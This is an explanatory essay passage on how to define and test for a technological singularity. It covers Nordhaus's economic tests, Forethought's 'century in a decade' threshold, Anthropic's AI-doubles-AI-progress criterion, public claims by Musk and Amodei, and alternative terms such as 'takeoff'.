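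### Nordhaus's tests

In a revised draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; published 2021), the economist William Nordhaus dates the singularity to the time when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year. He looked for signs that the economy was approaching such a threshold.

He first observes that cheap computing does not necessarily speed up the whole economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but people still need food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on the economy depends on how easily producers can replace these inputs with information capital, such as computers and programs.

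Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25 and information capital becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour, producers use roughly 12.5 per cent more of it relative to labour, so they spend a larger share of their money on it. If the elasticity is below 1, the share shrinks, and better computers eventually make hardly any difference to growth.

With an elasticity above 1, information capital in the end accounts for nearly all production. Let *K* be the amount of this capital and *A* its productivity, which grows at a constant rate *h*. Output is then *Y* = *cAK*, where *c* is a constant. If people invest a fixed fraction *s* of output in new capital, the growth rate of output is

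*h* + *sY*/*K* = *h* + *scA*

Since *A* grows exponentially, so does the second term. Growth therefore keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation never changes, as the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out. Nordhaus calls this unbounded growth a singularity, but it is essentially double exponential growth, which is finite at every date. His model gives the singularity a date only because of the 20 per cent threshold.

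In his simulation, the growth rate passes 20 per cent when capital's share of national income passes 80 per cent. He derived six tests from the theory and applied them to American data from 2015 or earlier.

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Its growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
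| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | It has slowly fallen relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Its share has risen | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show rapid gains that the figures for computers miss | No broad gains of this kind | Negative |

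The last test concerns the claim that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. If firms were getting much better computers than the statistics showed, the unmeasured improvement should appear as rapid productivity growth in the industries using them.

Two of the six tests were only weakly positive. At its recent pace, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". The published article's opening pages, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), call this conclusion tentative.

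The tests changed between versions. A forum thread, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists tests that include faster wage growth and cheaper capital goods, though its participants disagree about whether there are six or seven. They agree that only two point towards a singularity, and only after about a century. One participant takes the results as real evidence against an early singularity, because periods of slow growth tend to last. He also notes that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of recent data and a model with strong assumptions.

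The first test deserves the most attention because the elasticity determines whether growth in this model accelerates or stagnates, with the border at exactly 1. Nordhaus admits that on this question "the data speak softly if at all". The other tests describe the economy before AI systems could do much research or programming. His dates also come from extending trends at a steady pace, although the theory predicts that they will speed up. The tests are most useful as the "running scoreboard" he hoped to keep. They would give early warning of a gradual change, but a software explosion lasting a few months could be over before the annual statistics appeared.

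### A century in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets a threshold for technology instead of output. It starts from all the scientific, intellectual and technological developments that readers would expect by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the past century. The threshold is met if all of them happen within ten years.

At that pace, everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 would have fit into the decade after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People themselves would not speed up, so a fairer comparison might be a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

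The period is definite, but no statistical agency publishes a figure for total technological progress. Checking the claim would also require an estimate of how much progress would have occurred by 2125 at the normal pace. Historians could list the expected inventions in advance and check which had arrived, but they would have to decide how to weigh a cure for cancer against a better battery. The paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than drug development or particle physics, so some fields might make a century of progress in the decade while others made only twenty years' worth.

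"At the same rate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the same growth rate or the same average slope. Suppose we measure technology by world output, and that output has grown by 3 per cent a year for a century, from 1 unit to about 19. Another century at the same growth rate would multiply output by 19 again, while a century at the same average slope would add 18 units, not quite doubling it. The table shows what each reading would require if the change took ten years.

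| | Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years, starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 1900 | about 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| A century in a decade, same slope | 7% | 10 years | 195 |
| Nordhaus's threshold | 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
| Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
| A century in a decade, same growth rate | 34% | 2.3 years | 1,922 |

The last reading is probably closer to what Forethought means, and it gives a threshold near Davidson's. But a century's worth of technological progress could happen before factories, hospitals and governments used much of it, so output might lag well behind.

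The argument that this will happen is based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. According to the paper, AI companies can run about 25 times as much AI labour each year as the year before, because the systems become ten times more efficient and the available computing power grows 2.5 times. Once AI labour matches human labour in research, total effort would grow far faster than it does now. That makes a large acceleration more plausible, but how much progress the extra effort would produce depends on the returns to research, which are still very uncertain.

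### Twice the pace of AI research

Anthropic uses a narrower threshold in deciding how dangerous its own systems have become. AI has to double the pace of AI progress, and the acceleration has to be sustained. A doubling caused by something else, such as more staff or more chips, would not count.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic developed in early 2026, shows why the definition needs both conditions. The title of an analysis of its test results, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, implies two months of progress at more than four times the usual pace, well over the threshold. But Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". By that account, the model did not meet the definition.

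Verifying this from outside is difficult because it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, and the best evidence is inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed an earlier set of Anthropic's claims partly from a confidential document that included results from the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. An independent check is therefore possible but depends on what the company chooses to share.

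Making workers faster also speeds up progress by less than it speeds up the workers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI let the company's staff work four times as fast, AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast, because other parts of the work would not speed up. If each doubling of labour speed has the same effect, staff would have to work between five and six times as fast to double the pace of progress. The post's author thinks even the fourfold speed-up is very unlikely to have happened. A company could therefore truthfully report that its programmers were three times as productive and still be well short of the threshold.

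### Whether a cutoff is arbitrary

These cutoffs are conventions, like the voting age, and nothing special happens at any of them. An economy that grows by 29 per cent a year doubles in 2.7 years, and one that grows by 31 per cent doubles about two months sooner.

Like "night", the word "singularity" can have clear cases without a sharp boundary. A critic might argue that growth of 3 per cent a year is not a singularity, and that adding a tenth of a percentage point cannot turn an ordinary economy into one. Repeating that step often enough would imply that growth of 3,000 per cent is not a singularity either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same argument seems to prove that no number of grains makes a heap. They disagree about where the argument goes wrong, but almost everyone rejects its conclusion.

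The exact threshold matters less when the forecasts in dispute are far apart. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by less than 2 per cent over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply output nearly fourteenfold. A threshold of 10 per cent a year would separate these forecasts as well as one of 30 per cent.

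If growth instead rose gradually to 25 per cent and stayed there, the answer would depend on the cutoff. Nordhaus would say that the singularity had arrived, while Davidson would say that explosive growth had not, even though output would be 87 times as large after twenty years. It would be sensible to report the growth rate rather than argue about the label.

A stated cutoff still has a large advantage over "nearly vertical", because events can show that a forecast was wrong. If world output never grows by more than 30 per cent in a year before 2100, anyone who predicted explosive growth by then was mistaken. But 30 per cent may not be the right number, and output may not be the right measure, since a government might lose control of its AI systems while the economy grew by 4 per cent.

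### Claims that the singularity has begun

In early 2026 Elon Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity". *« NOUS SOMMES ENTRÉS DANS LA SINGULARITÉ »* (2026), an article in Tesla Mag, a French magazine for Tesla enthusiasts, explains the singularity as the point where curves of progress become vertical. Musk's sentence does not mention a curve. The magazine also quotes him as saying that AI compresses years of work into a few days.

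If that were true of research in general, the acceleration would far exceed both Forethought's tenfold threshold and Anthropic's twofold one. The claim is much more plausible for particular tasks, such as writing a program, but bottlenecks would then limit the effect on research as a whole. World output is not growing by 20 or 30 per cent a year, so the claim meets neither economic threshold.

Musk welcomed people to the singularity again in November. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he had proved it with Claude's help. Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, but he did not say which model he meant or offer evidence.

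This second claim is about ability, so the right test is the definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an astonishing achievement, but in only one field. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots could not match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. His examples are a good reason to doubt that the "nearly every field" condition is met, though a weaker one if the definition covers only intellectual work. They don't show whether progress is fast.

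Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more limited claim in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used that term for an AI system able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet".

Both statements can be true if Amodei meant that a process had begun and the earlier document described its completion. But "starting" then needs a threshold too. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so some feedback of this kind is old. Full autonomy would be new and fairly easy to recognise. Anyone setting a threshold between the two has to specify how much of the work AI must do and how much human direction is allowed. Amodei's claim, like Good's, is about the cause of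 progress. It could be correct even if AI had sped up research by only a tenth, but it would meet Anthropic's threshold only if AI had doubled the pace.

Altman said that people are now in the singularity but, like Musk in his first post, did not specify what would make the claim false.

### Dropping the word

One response is to stop using the term "singularity". AI alignment researchers have largely done so, and AISafety.info lists some replacement terms. These include "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff", which means the transition to superintelligence. A takeoff may be fast or slow, and continuous or discontinuous.

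These terms separate questions that "singularity" combines. A takeoff can be continuous, with no sudden jump, and still become very fast. It can also be sudden without recursive self-improvement, if human engineers make a large enough advance alone. Yudkowsky now thinks this may happen first.

New terms still need numbers to define them. Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends in hyperbolic growth, which would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. It is slow only compared with a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence in days or weeks. A reader who didn't know the comparison would probably imagine much slower growth.

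Forecasts would lose little by dropping the word "singularity". "World output will grow by more than 30 per cent in some year before 2100" and "AI will do all the work of designing its successor" are both better without it. Historians would miss it more, since Vinge, Kurzweil and their critics argued under that name for decades, and readers need the word to find what they wrote. It is also a convenient name for the suspicion that superhuman machines, very rapid change and an unpredictable future will arrive together. None of the narrower terms covers all three, but someone who expects them together can list them, as Bostrom did in 1998.
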